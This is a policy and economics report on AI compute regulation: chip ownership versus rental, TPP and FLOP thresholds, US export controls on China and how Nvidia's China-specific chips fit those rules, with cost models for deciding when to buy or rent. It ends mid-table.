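# Owned Hardware, Rented Cloud Access and Compute Thresholds: How Rules Shift the Use of AI Computing Power

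## Owning, renting and counting computing power

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialized chips, and several governments now restrict or monitor it. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to sell the most capable AI chips to China. Other rules impose duties on companies that rent out computing power, or on developers whose training runs exceed a certain size. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, explained the American reasoning in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks such chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

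A company constrained by one of these rules can comply and make do with less computing power. It can also rent chips it is not allowed to buy, place chips in another country, or plan its training so that the total computation stays below a threshold. Which option works best depends largely on what the rule counts and whom it binds.

### Chips, clusters and clouds

An AI chip is a processor designed for the huge numbers of multiplications and additions that neural networks require. The Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), has become the usual unit of comparison. AMD and Huawei sell rival chips, while Google designs its own TPU and Amazon its own Trainium.

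Large models need many chips at once. NVIDIA offers the H100 in servers of four or eight, where the chips exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes per second, and another network connects the servers into a cluster. A data center is the building that houses the servers, with its power supply and cooling. Operators often state its size in terms of electrical power, because they have to secure power years ahead.

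A cloud provider owns or leases data centers and rents out their capacity over a network. Customers can send in data and programs from anywhere and get results back without ever possessing the chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run the big general-purpose clouds. CoreWeave, which is smaller, specializes in AI. The industry calls the largest data-center operators hyperscalers, a group that includes Meta, although Meta builds mostly for its own use.

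### Who owns a chip, where it stands and who uses it

Unlike a laptop, which its owner usually keeps and uses, AI chips are often owned by one company and used by another from somewhere else. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX. By May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor, had agreed to rent all of it, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry's hardware. The site holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. The rental contract changed who used the chips, but not who owned them or where they were.

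That arrangement is unusual only in that the hardware's owner is a rival lab. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about a quarter. The best-known developers mostly rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much they use. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would have the same peak performance.

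| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
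| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

The ranges are wide, especially for the labs inside Google and Meta, because neither company publishes how it divides its chips between frontier models, advertising systems and (at Google) outside customers. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, more than OpenAI rented, but its AI lab probably had access to fewer than OpenAI did. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI guesses that around 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at that point, or perhaps 12 million if installation takes longer than assumed. The five labs therefore used between about two fifths and half of the total.

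The gap between owning and using compute matters more for China, and the public figures are less informative. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it doesn't measure how much compute Chinese developers can use.

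A law can restrict who owns a chip through a ban on sales, where it is through a list of forbidden destinations, or who uses it through a limit on remote access. A rule about one of these does not cover changes in the others. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, nobody sold a chip and nothing crossed a border, so a rule about sales or shipments would not have applied. No such rule was at stake in that case, because both companies are American. Use is also the quickest of the three to change, because a new user needs only a contract and a login, while a change of owner requires a buyer and a change of location requires transport.

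Use is the hardest measure of computing power to define. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips and sells the output to its own customers. OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total and estimates that including it would raise the total by about 25%, and at most 50%. A statistician can choose a convention and explain it in a footnote, but a regulator who limits "use" has to specify in the rule whether such capacity counts, because that could determine whether a company near the limit exceeds it.

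### Units: capacity and work done

The US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP: its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. The H100 makes a good worked example, partly because its advertised speed needs a correction first. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The asterisk, as the NVIDIA datasheet explains, marks a figure "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without the shortcut the speed is half as high, about 989 trillion. Then

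989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

At 8 bits the chip performs twice as many operations, each on numbers half as long, so the product is the same. The formula includes the bit length because a chip's rating would otherwise depend on which precision its maker chose to quote. The arithmetic can be checked against a US rule of January 2025, which set a quota of 790,000,000 TPP per country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP each.

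The H100-equivalent is also based on peak speed. Epoch AI converts between chips by their highest 8-bit rating and warns that real usefulness depends on the workload. By rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, but the chips may compare differently in practice. TPP has the same weakness, because a chip runs below its peak when data reaches it too slowly. Partly for that reason, some rules limit memory bandwidth separately.

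Electricity is a poor unit for a rule on computing power because newer chips do more with the same power, so a limit in megawatts would loosen every year without being amended. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A gigawatt therefore supplied roughly half a million H100-equivalents at the start of the period and about 900,000 at the end.

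All of these are measures of capacity: how much computing a set of chips could do per second. Training thresholds count something else, the total number of operations that went into a model, in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation; FLOP/s is the rate). The relation is the one between kilowatts and kilowatt-hours:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × time.

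An H100 that sustains 40% of its peak speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. At that rate, a thousand H100s need about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and ten thousand need 29 days. A limit on capacity therefore slows a developer down but doesn't cap the total computation it can eventually perform. If the limit is instead on the size of each training run, a company can own a very large fleet of chips and still keep every model below it.

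The two kinds of limit also cover different activities. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI found that most of the research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A per-run threshold therefore covers a fairly small part of what a lab's chips do in a year, while a cap on capacity affects all of it. Capacity is also easier for an outsider to check because it appears in purchase orders and rental contracts, whereas the size of a run depends on how long and how intensively the chips were used, and on which jobs belong to the same model.

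### Four kinds of threshold

The oldest current limit applies to individual chips. Since the October 2023 revision, the strictest US category has covered data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment*, it also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, roughly TPP per square millimeter of silicon, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted large chip. However, a per-chip limit classifies an H100 the same way whether a buyer has one or a warehouse full.

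A limit on a customer's capacity counts the quantity of computing power. The US rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, applies once a data center gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Any such rule must specify whether the total covers one building or several, and one subsidiary or the whole corporate group. The country quota of January 2025 worked similarly but applied to nations instead of customers, and a government could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances.

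Training-run thresholds, such as 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California, apply to a model regardless of who owns the hardware it is trained on. By themselves, they therefore give developers no reason to prefer renting or buying chips, though they may give them a reason to train differently.

The remaining kind of threshold is based on a supplier's or developer's whole business. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter that wants a chip such as the Nvidia H200 considered for sale to China to certify that its total shipments of that product to China and Macau will be at most 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. A maker that has shipped 200,000 units to US customers can ship at most 100,000 to China and Macau, and the limit rises by one for every two more units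 it ships to US customers. Revenue thresholds are also of this kind. Some duties in California's law on frontier AI apply only above a certain annual revenue, so a small company and a large one can train the same model under different obligations.

### Licenses and the headquarters test

An export license is a government's permission for a particular transaction, with a named item, recipient and use. US law requires one for direct exports of controlled chips, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. How much the requirement restricts these transactions depends on the review policy. Officials normally grant the license under a presumption of approval, normally refuse it under a presumption of denial, and weigh each application individually under case-by-case review.

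In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security set a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for Macau or for Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. It set a presumption of approval for other destinations that needed a license, except for any entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country. Under this headquarters test, a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese regardless of its address or where the chips would be installed, so the seller has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent.

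The test can produce odd results when combined with a rule based on location. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth if the user was in China. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. As written, the rules gave a Chinese company a better chance of a license for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own data center in Malaysia.

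A rule can also deliberately consider both where a company is headquartered and where its computing power is located. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted data-center operators by where their ultimate parent company was headquartered. It gave companies from the United States and 18 allied countries access to a worldwide authorization but limited where they could put their computing power, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the remote-access rule formally rescinded it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

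For three years after 2023, the headquarters test applied to the recipient of the chips. If a Malaysian company bought them for its own data center, the recipient was Malaysian, and it could then rent the capacity to a customer in China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that before November 2026, companies that the rules kept from buying the chips could still use them through data centers abroad. A limit on buying may therefore push users toward renting, provided that somebody who is allowed to buy will rent to them. Conversely, if cloud providers have to identify their customers, report on them or cap what they use, a customer who is free to buy may decide that its own hardware is less trouble. The strength of either effect depends on what renting and owning cost before the rule, and on how much expense or trouble the rule adds to one of them.

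## How a rule changes the choice between buying and renting

The owner of an AI chip pays for it even when it is idle. A customer who rents by the hour usually pays a higher rate, but only for the hours used. Which option is cheaper therefore depends on utilization, the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the chip does useful work. A rule adds to the cost of either buying or renting or, if it is a ban, removes one of those options.

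### What an hour on an owned chip costs

A buyer pays for a server once and uses it for years, so the purchase price first has to become a yearly figure. The usual method treats the purchase like a mortgage: it finds the equal annual payment that would repay the price, with interest, over the hardware's life. At an interest rate r and a life of n years, each dollar of purchase price costs

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

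dollars a year. At 9.33% over five years, that comes to about 26 cents.

CloudZero (2026), which sells software for tracking cloud spending, puts a new server with eight H100 chips at $250,000 to $320,000 in the last quarter of 2026, and typically at about $285,000. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how AI companies bill for computation, starts from the same price and adds 18% for networking and storage. Its other assumptions produce this annual bill:

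| Item | Annual cost per server |
|---|---|
| Server, networking and storage ($336,300), repaid over five years at 9.33% | $87,200 |
| Operations, such as staff and repairs, at 3.5% of the capital | $11,800 |
| Space and power capacity in a data center | $20,200 |
| Total | $119,200 |

The total works out at about $14,900 per chip, or $1.70 for every hour of the year. A chip that works 70% of the time therefore costs $2.43 per working hour, at 90% it costs $1.90, and at 50% it costs $3.40. Electricity comes on top. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the paper's price, a server at full rated power uses about 21 cents' worth per chip each hour. With F for the annual fixed cost per chip, u for utilization and e for electricity,

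cost of an owned hour = F / (8,760 × u) + e.

These inputs are assumptions rather than a supplier's actual figures, and other reasonable choices give quite different answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses a simpler formula that includes depreciation, electricity and maintenance but leaves out interest, networking and the cost of space. For the server above, that formula gives about $1.15 an hour at full use, compared with $1.91 from the fuller calculation.

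The useful life of the hardware can matter even more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spreading the up-front cost over the life of the equipment brings the total to $8.5 billion a year. That total would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. In the H100 example, a three-year life raises the fixed cost from $1.70 an hour to $2.36.

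### The break-even point

Owning becomes cheaper once utilization passes the level at which both options cost the same. For a rental price p, that break-even utilization is

u* = F / (8,760 × (p − e)),

or 1.70 / (p − 0.21) for the H100 example.

Rental prices rose steeply in 2026. An hour on an H100 cost just under $2 at the start of the year and nearly $3 by August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report citing the data firm Silicon Data. Nebius, a specialized AI cloud provider, raised its on-demand price, for customers who make no commitment, from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) took those prices from a customer notice that users had reposted online.

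| H100 rental price per hour | Break-even utilization |
|---|---|
| $2.00 (market price, January 2026) | 95% |
| $3.00 (market price, August 2026) | 61% |
| $3.85 (Nebius on demand, before October 2026) | 47% |
| $4.50 (Nebius on demand, from October 2026) | 40% |

In January, buying saved money only for a company that kept its chips busy nearly all the time. By October, a company that would otherwise rent at Nebius's list price could leave its own chips idle more than half the time and still save money. Most of that change came from higher rents, since purchase prices held steadier over the year, according to CloudZero. The break-even point is even lower for a newer chip, Nvidia's B300. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of an eight-chip B300 server, including power and cooling, at $1.013 million, or about $2.90 per chip-hour at full use. At Nebius's October price of $9.50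 per chip-hour, buying breaks even at about 30% utilization.

List prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that most rentals run for six months or longer at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis's index of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The company sells such data and arranges some rentals, so it has an interest in this market, but the other price series also rose.

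A customer with a one-year contract pays for idle hours just as an owner does, so utilization barely affects the comparison between the contract price and the cost of owning, which is $1.91 an hour at full use. On these figures, renting was cheaper than owning in October 2025 and more expensive in March 2026, although the rules had not changed. The result also depends on how long the buyer expects the chip to last. With a three-year life, owning costs $2.57 an hour, and the March contract would still have been cheaper.

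### Adding the cost of a rule

Suppose a rule adds a cost a to each hour on an owned chip, through license applications, legal advice and delay. It may also add a cost b to each rented hour, for instance because the provider has to check customers' identities and passes on the expense. A user who would otherwise have bought will switch to renting when

a − b > p − (F / (8,760 × u) + e).

The right-hand side is what the user was saving per hour by owning. A company that uses its H100s 70% of the time pays $2.64 per chip for each hour of use. If renting costs $3, owning saves it 36 cents an hour, or about $17,700 a year on an eight-chip server. A one-off compliance cost of roughly $68,000 per server, about a quarter of the purchase price, would cancel that saving over five years. At a rental price of $4.50, the compliance cost would have to exceed the price of the server itself before the company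 switched to renting.

A modest charge changes the decision only for users who were already close to the break-even point between buying and renting. Because rental prices change, the same rule may shift many companies one year and hardly any the next. It can also affect large and small users differently. An identity check that costs $5,000 per customer adds 50 cents per chip-hour to a job of 10,000 chip-hours, but only half a cent per chip-hour to a job of a million.

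Where a government restricts chip sales, the purchase price may rise because buyers compete for the few chips that reach them. China offers a rough example. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from the Chinese price-reporting service SMM, recorded an offer of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in September 2026. The highest rent for one in the Shanghai region was then 85,000 yuan a month, so the purchase price equaled 40 months' rent at that rate. On the international market, an H100 server costs $285,000, or about 21 months' rent at a contract price of $2.35 per chip-hour.

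SMM warns that a single quotation can't establish the market level, but the difference is in the direction the model predicts for a rule that obstructs imports but lets people rent out chips already in the country. The gap seems larger for newer hardware. A November 2026 report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, cites the Financial Times for the price of a B300 system, which is about $600,000 internationally and reportedly 18.5 million yuan in China, more than four times as much.

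### When buying is forbidden

A ban on purchases is the limiting case, in which no saving is large enough to make buying possible. The user now weighs the rental price against the value of the work the chip would do, and gives up any computing worth less than the rent. To judge the effect of the ban, one needs to know how much of the lost capacity users make up by renting:

replacement share = extra capacity rented because of the rule ÷ owned capacity lost because of the rule.

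Suppose a company would have owned 140 units of compute and rented 20 without the ban. The ban leaves it with the 40 units it already had, 100 fewer than it would have owned. It responds by renting 80 units instead of 20. The extra 60 units replace 60 of the missing 100, a replacement share of 60%. The company's total compute therefore falls by 40 units, from 160 to 120, rather than by 100.

The numerator of the replacement share should include only the extra rentals caused by the ban. If the company's business was growing and it would have rented 50 units anyway, the ban accounts for 30 of the 80 rented units and the replacement share is 30%. The invoices look the same whether or not the company would have rented those 50 units anyway, and nobody can directly observe how much it would have rented without the ban. In a fast-growing market, simply comparing rentals before and after a ban will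 usually overstate the replacement share.

The units also need to be comparable. If interruptions or slow data transfer mean that a rented unit does only 80% of the useful work of an owned one, the 60 extra rented units replace 48 owned units.

If a company lost 100 units of computing power and replaced 60% of it with extra rentals, a further rule that stopped those rentals could raise its net loss from 40 units to 100. If it had replaced only 10%, the same rule would add much less to the loss, raising it from 90 units to 100. Other substitutes, such as domestic or smuggled chips, would reduce the loss in either case.

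A single company can usually rent as much computing power as it likes without affecting the price, but all the companies in a country can't do so together. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, providers had sold out of on-demand capacity for every type of chip, and customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. New renters in such a market mostly displace other renters until providers install more hardware. But a ban on sales to one group of buyers can ease that shortage if the manufacturer instead sells the same chips to cloud providers that will rent to those buyers.

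### Why rented chips are an imperfect substitute

The cost model treats an hour on an H100 as the same product whether the chip is owned or rented, but renters give up some advantages of ownership, starting with security of supply. SemiAnalysis describes a market that ranges from on-demand capacity to four- or five-year contracts, which AI labs use to lock in clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts. A five-year contract comes close to ownership because it covers much of the chip's working life and often lets the customer help design the cluster. But it also commits the customer for the full term, and providers had begun to get prepayments above 20% even on these long deals.

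Shorter contracts expose the customer to price changes at renewal. Nvidia's finance chief told investors in November 2026 that multi-year renewals for H100-generation chips cost up to twice the original price, IT之家 reported. An owner avoids that increase but risks new chips making the old ones nearly worthless, as most market observers expected until late 2025.

Data-transfer laws can rule out foreign clouds for some kinds of work. The European Union restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, and China requires a government security assessment before companies export certain types of data. Such laws may barely affect a developer that trains on public web pages, but they may prevent a hospital or bank from sending its records abroad. Even when a transfer is legal, moving a petabyte of training data takes more than nine days on a 10-gigabit-per-second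 line.

Distance also causes delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip to a data center 10,000 kilometers away takes at least a tenth of a second. This matters little for training, because the heavy traffic runs between chips within the cluster. It matters more for a service that answers users in real time, especially if each answer requires several exchanges in sequence.

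A renter also puts its data and its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, on somebody else's machines. Encryption protects stored files, and some chips can also protect data during processing, but the renter must still trust the provider's staff and the courts and security services of the country where the servers are.

The provider can also cut off service for a breach of contract, on a government's orders or under pressure from its own supplier. IT之家, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia's sales staff had told data-center and cloud partners to reserve at least 51% of their services for non-Chinese customers in future contracts. A manufacturer can't take back a server after selling it, though it can refuse to supply parts, repairs or software updates. This gives regulators a reason to allow rental where they would forbid a sale, since a government can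 stop rented access later but will struggle to recover exported chips.

All these drawbacks have the same effect as increasing b in the switching condition. A company that would pay 50 cents an hour to keep control of its chips will keep buying until the rule raises the hourly cost of ownership by 50 cents more than the switching point based on cost alone.

### Notches and bunching

A rule may also apply only above a certain quantity. Economists call the threshold a notch if crossing it makes the total cost jump, for example because a company then needs a license or an annual audit. A company that wants slightly more than the threshold has to decide whether the extra chips are worth the jump in cost.

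Let x* be the number of chips the company would choose without the rule and T the limit. Giving up the last chip costs almost nothing, because that chip was barely worth its price. Each further cut hurts more. If the net value of an additional chip declines by k dollars with every chip the company already has, the profit lost by stopping at the limit is the area of a triangle:

loss from stopping = ½ × k × (x* − T)².

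If crossing the limit costs C, the company stops there whenever this loss is smaller than C, or

x* < T + √(2C / k).

Suppose the limit is 1,000 chips, crossing it costs $1 million a year, and k is $100 a year. The square root is then about 141. Companies that want between 1,001 and 1,141 chips settle for 1,000, while those that want more than 1,141 pay the $1 million and get as many as they want. A chart of companies by number of chips would show a cluster at the limit, called bunching, and a gap just above it.

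A gradual charge produces much less bunching at the limit. If an annual charge of $2,000 for each chip above 1,000 replaces the $1 million charge, a company that wanted 1,500 chips cuts back to 1,480 and pays $960,000, nearly as much as before. A company that wants 1,050 chips now pays $2,000 instead of $1 million for the first chip over the limit, so it buys 1,030. Only companies that want between 1,000 and 1,020 chips stop at the limit. The width of this range for a charge t is t / k, which here is 2,000 / 100 = 20 chips.

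Real distributions are less tidy, since some companies don't know the rule and others can't adjust in such small steps. In one of the best-measured cases, French labor law required firms with 50 or more employees to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) examined the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees, with a sharp drop at the threshold. It estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor, and that the loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP if wages could adjust only partly and 0.9% if they were fully flexible.

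Bunching shows that a threshold influences decisions, but it doesn't show how a company got below the threshold. The company may have reduced its computing, or spread the same amount over subsidiaries, sites or rented capacity that the rule doesn't add together. A company will prefer to spread its computing if that costs less than both C and the loss from stopping. Regulators then see companies complying with the limit while total use is unchanged.

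### Evidence from a British tax allowance

Outside export control, economists have used a British tax break to measure how businesses choose between hardware and cloud services. HMRC's *Evaluation of the Annual Investment Allowance* (2025) explains that the tax break, the Annual Investment Allowance, lets a business deduct all its qualifying spending on plant and machinery from its taxable profits, up to an annual limit. The allowance covers servers but not cloud fees, so in the cost model it lowers F without changing p.

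*Do Capital Incentives Distort Technology Diffusion?* (DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues, 2024) uses the government's repeated changes to the limit. The limit began at £50,000 in 2008, rose to £100,000 in 2010, fell to £25,000 in 2012 and jumped to £250,000 in 2013. The paper cites an earlier estimate that the 2010 increase reduced the cost of capital for an extra pound of investment between £50,000 and £100,000 by 28% to 31%, depending on how the firm financed it.

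DeStefano and colleagues classified firms by their average investment in 2005 and 2006, before the government announced the allowance. Classifying them by current investment would have been misleading, because firms could hold back spending to stay within the limit. A firm that had averaged £75,000 and whose accounting year ended in March was above the limit in 2010 and below it in 2011. It counted as affected from 2011 on, because the allowance would now cover additional investment. The researchers then compared how investment and cloud use changed in affected and unaffected firms.

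| Outcome, 2007–2013 | Effect on affected firms |
|---|---|
| Total capital investment | +61.7% |
| Hardware investment | +41.3% |
| Investment in land and buildings (not eligible) | No significant effect |
| Use of any cloud service | −16.5 percentage points |
| Cloud storage | −9.7 percentage points |
| Cloud databases | −9.4 percentage points |
| Cloud email and office software | No significant effect |

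The 16.5-point fall in cloud adoption is large relative to the average adoption rate of 28%. Cloud use fell for storage and databases, which a firm's own server can provide, but did not detectably fall for email or office software. This pattern supports the explanation that firms replaced cloud services with their own hardware. Adoption fell by about 37 points among firms with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 14 points among larger firms.

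The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Affected firms were by definition those that had invested less, and small firms might have taken up the cloud at a different pace anyway. The estimate fell from 16.5 points to 9 when DeStefano and colleagues let trends differ by number of employees, and to about 12 when they let them differ by industry. They could confirm that investment in the two groups had moved in parallel before the allowance, but they couldn't confirm this for cloud use because the survey didn't cover it until 2013. They assumed that no firm had used it in 2007.

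For AI chips, the finding supports the idea that some firms switch between owning and renting when a policy changes the relative cost. But it is weak evidence of how many AI developers would switch. The British policy made ownership cheaper and moved firms away from the cloud, whereas an export ban pushes firms towards it, and much more strongly. The typical purchases were also tiny by AI standards, since the entire 2013 allowance would have bought roughly one of today's eight-chip H100 servers. In knowledge-intensive industries, which are the most similar to AI development, the effect on cloud use was close to zero.

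The British figures cannot provide a replacement share either. The survey recorded only whether a firm used the cloud, so a firm that rented one server counted the same as one that rented thousands. Estimating the share for AI chips requires the amounts of owned and rented compute, along with an estimate of how much companies would have rented without the rule.

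## What Chinese companies could buy and what they could rent, 2022 to October 2026

Between October 2022 and October 2026, the US government changed the rules on selling AI chips to China four times, through three regulations and a letter to Nvidia, but barely changed the rules on renting them. Estimating a replacement share requires knowing which chips a Chinese company could lawfully buy at each point and which it could only rent.

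### Renting before the chip controls

The legal position on renting dates from the early days of cloud computing. In October 2008, a company asked whether the export rules applied to a service that let customers run programs on its computers over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that they did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

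Under the same reply, a provider exports any non-public software or technical instructions it sends a customer, although the computing itself is not an export. If a customer abroad downloads its results, the provider is not the exporter of those results. The provider also does not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

The one restriction BIS kept bars Americans from performing any service that they know will directly assist certain missile programs, or the development or use of chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the service will do so. But the company had explained that it couldn't see which computer programs its customers ran, and a provider in that position will rarely know enough for the restriction to apply.

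Limits on remote use already existed. One license exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, in person or over a network. BIS considered the restriction impractical for a cloud, where software assigns work to whichever machines are free, so it waived the restriction where nobody could tell which machine had served which user.

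The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, cautions that BIS wrote these opinions for particular sets of facts, not as a complete set of rules for cloud computing.

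The advice meant that a provider could install Nvidia A100 AI chips in Virginia and rent them to a company in Beijing without a license. If the provider installed them in Singapore instead, the export rules covered the shipment but not the rental.

### October 2022: two tests that a chip had to meet together

Before the controls, Chinese companies could buy the A100, which Nvidia had released in 2020. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that they bought about 198,000, equivalent to 62,000 H100s. The estimate is rough because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide and doesn't publish how many went to China.

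The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could transfer data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS adopted the name TPP only later. The A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of about 4,990 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The H100, which was just reaching the market, exceeded both thresholds by a wide margin.

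The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing transfer speed alone. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400. Their arithmetic speed was essentially unchanged. Nvidia could still sell the H800 in China even though its TPP was more than three times the rule's threshold.

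Slower links matter most when thousands of chips train one model. The chips have to exchange intermediate results at every step, and they sit idle if the data arrives late. A buyer who runs a model on a single server loses much less. Even in training, engineers can recover part of the loss. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and rearranged the work among them to get around the slower links. ChinaTalk calls the two chips barely downgraded and blames the design of the control.

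In this first year, renting offered a fairly small technical advantage. A Chinese company could rent H100s abroad with full-speed links, or buy H800s at home with the same peak speed but slower links.

### October 2023: total performance and density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the test for transfer speed. BIS explained in its 2023 rule that it had learned of additional chips that could train AI models nearly as well as those it had restricted. From then on, a TPP of 4,800 or more was enough by itself to put a data-center chip in the strictest category, which now included the A800 and the H800. The density test described earlier also applied.

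BIS also created a second category for weaker chips, and the H20 makes sense only in light of it.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strictest | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Second | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Second | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A company shipping a chip in the second category to China had to notify BIS first and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needed a license. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay out of both categories. By ChinaTalk's conversion, an H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, which is about 2,370 TPP, just below the 2,400 in the third row.

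The last row, meant to catch small, efficient chips, would still have covered a chip of that speed if its silicon had been small enough. But Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, with many of its computing units switched off. Dividing 2,370 by 814 gives a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2, so the row did not cover the chip.

| Chip | Change made for China | Units bought | H100-equivalents |
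|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Links slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Links slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | TPP cut from about 15,800 to 2,370 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

These ChinaTalk estimates, which rely on Epoch AI's data, are firmer than the A100 estimate because Nvidia made the three models for China. They allow a rough comparison of the two limits. In about a year, Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s equivalent to 155,000 H100s, or nearly 13,000 a month. Over the next year and a half, they bought H20s equivalent to 224,000 H100s, or a little over 12,000 a month.

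So the tighter limit barely changed the monthly amount of peak computing power Chinese companies bought from Nvidia. It still had an effect, since worldwide demand for AI chips grew enormously in those years and Chinese companies would probably have bought far more H100s if they could. The limit also made the computing power more awkward to use, because buyers needed nearly seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100, along with the extra servers, network equipment and floor space.

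A Chinese company could now buy an H20 or rent an H100, which had nearly seven times the peak speed.

### Why the H20 ran models better than its TPP suggests

TPP measures arithmetic speed, but a chip running a language model often spends more time reading the model's weights from memory than doing arithmetic. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, and has somewhat more memory. The 2023 limits did not count memory speed or capacity.

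Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte. To generate a token, which is a word or part of one, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes and perform about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total. At peak speed that takes:

| Step | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
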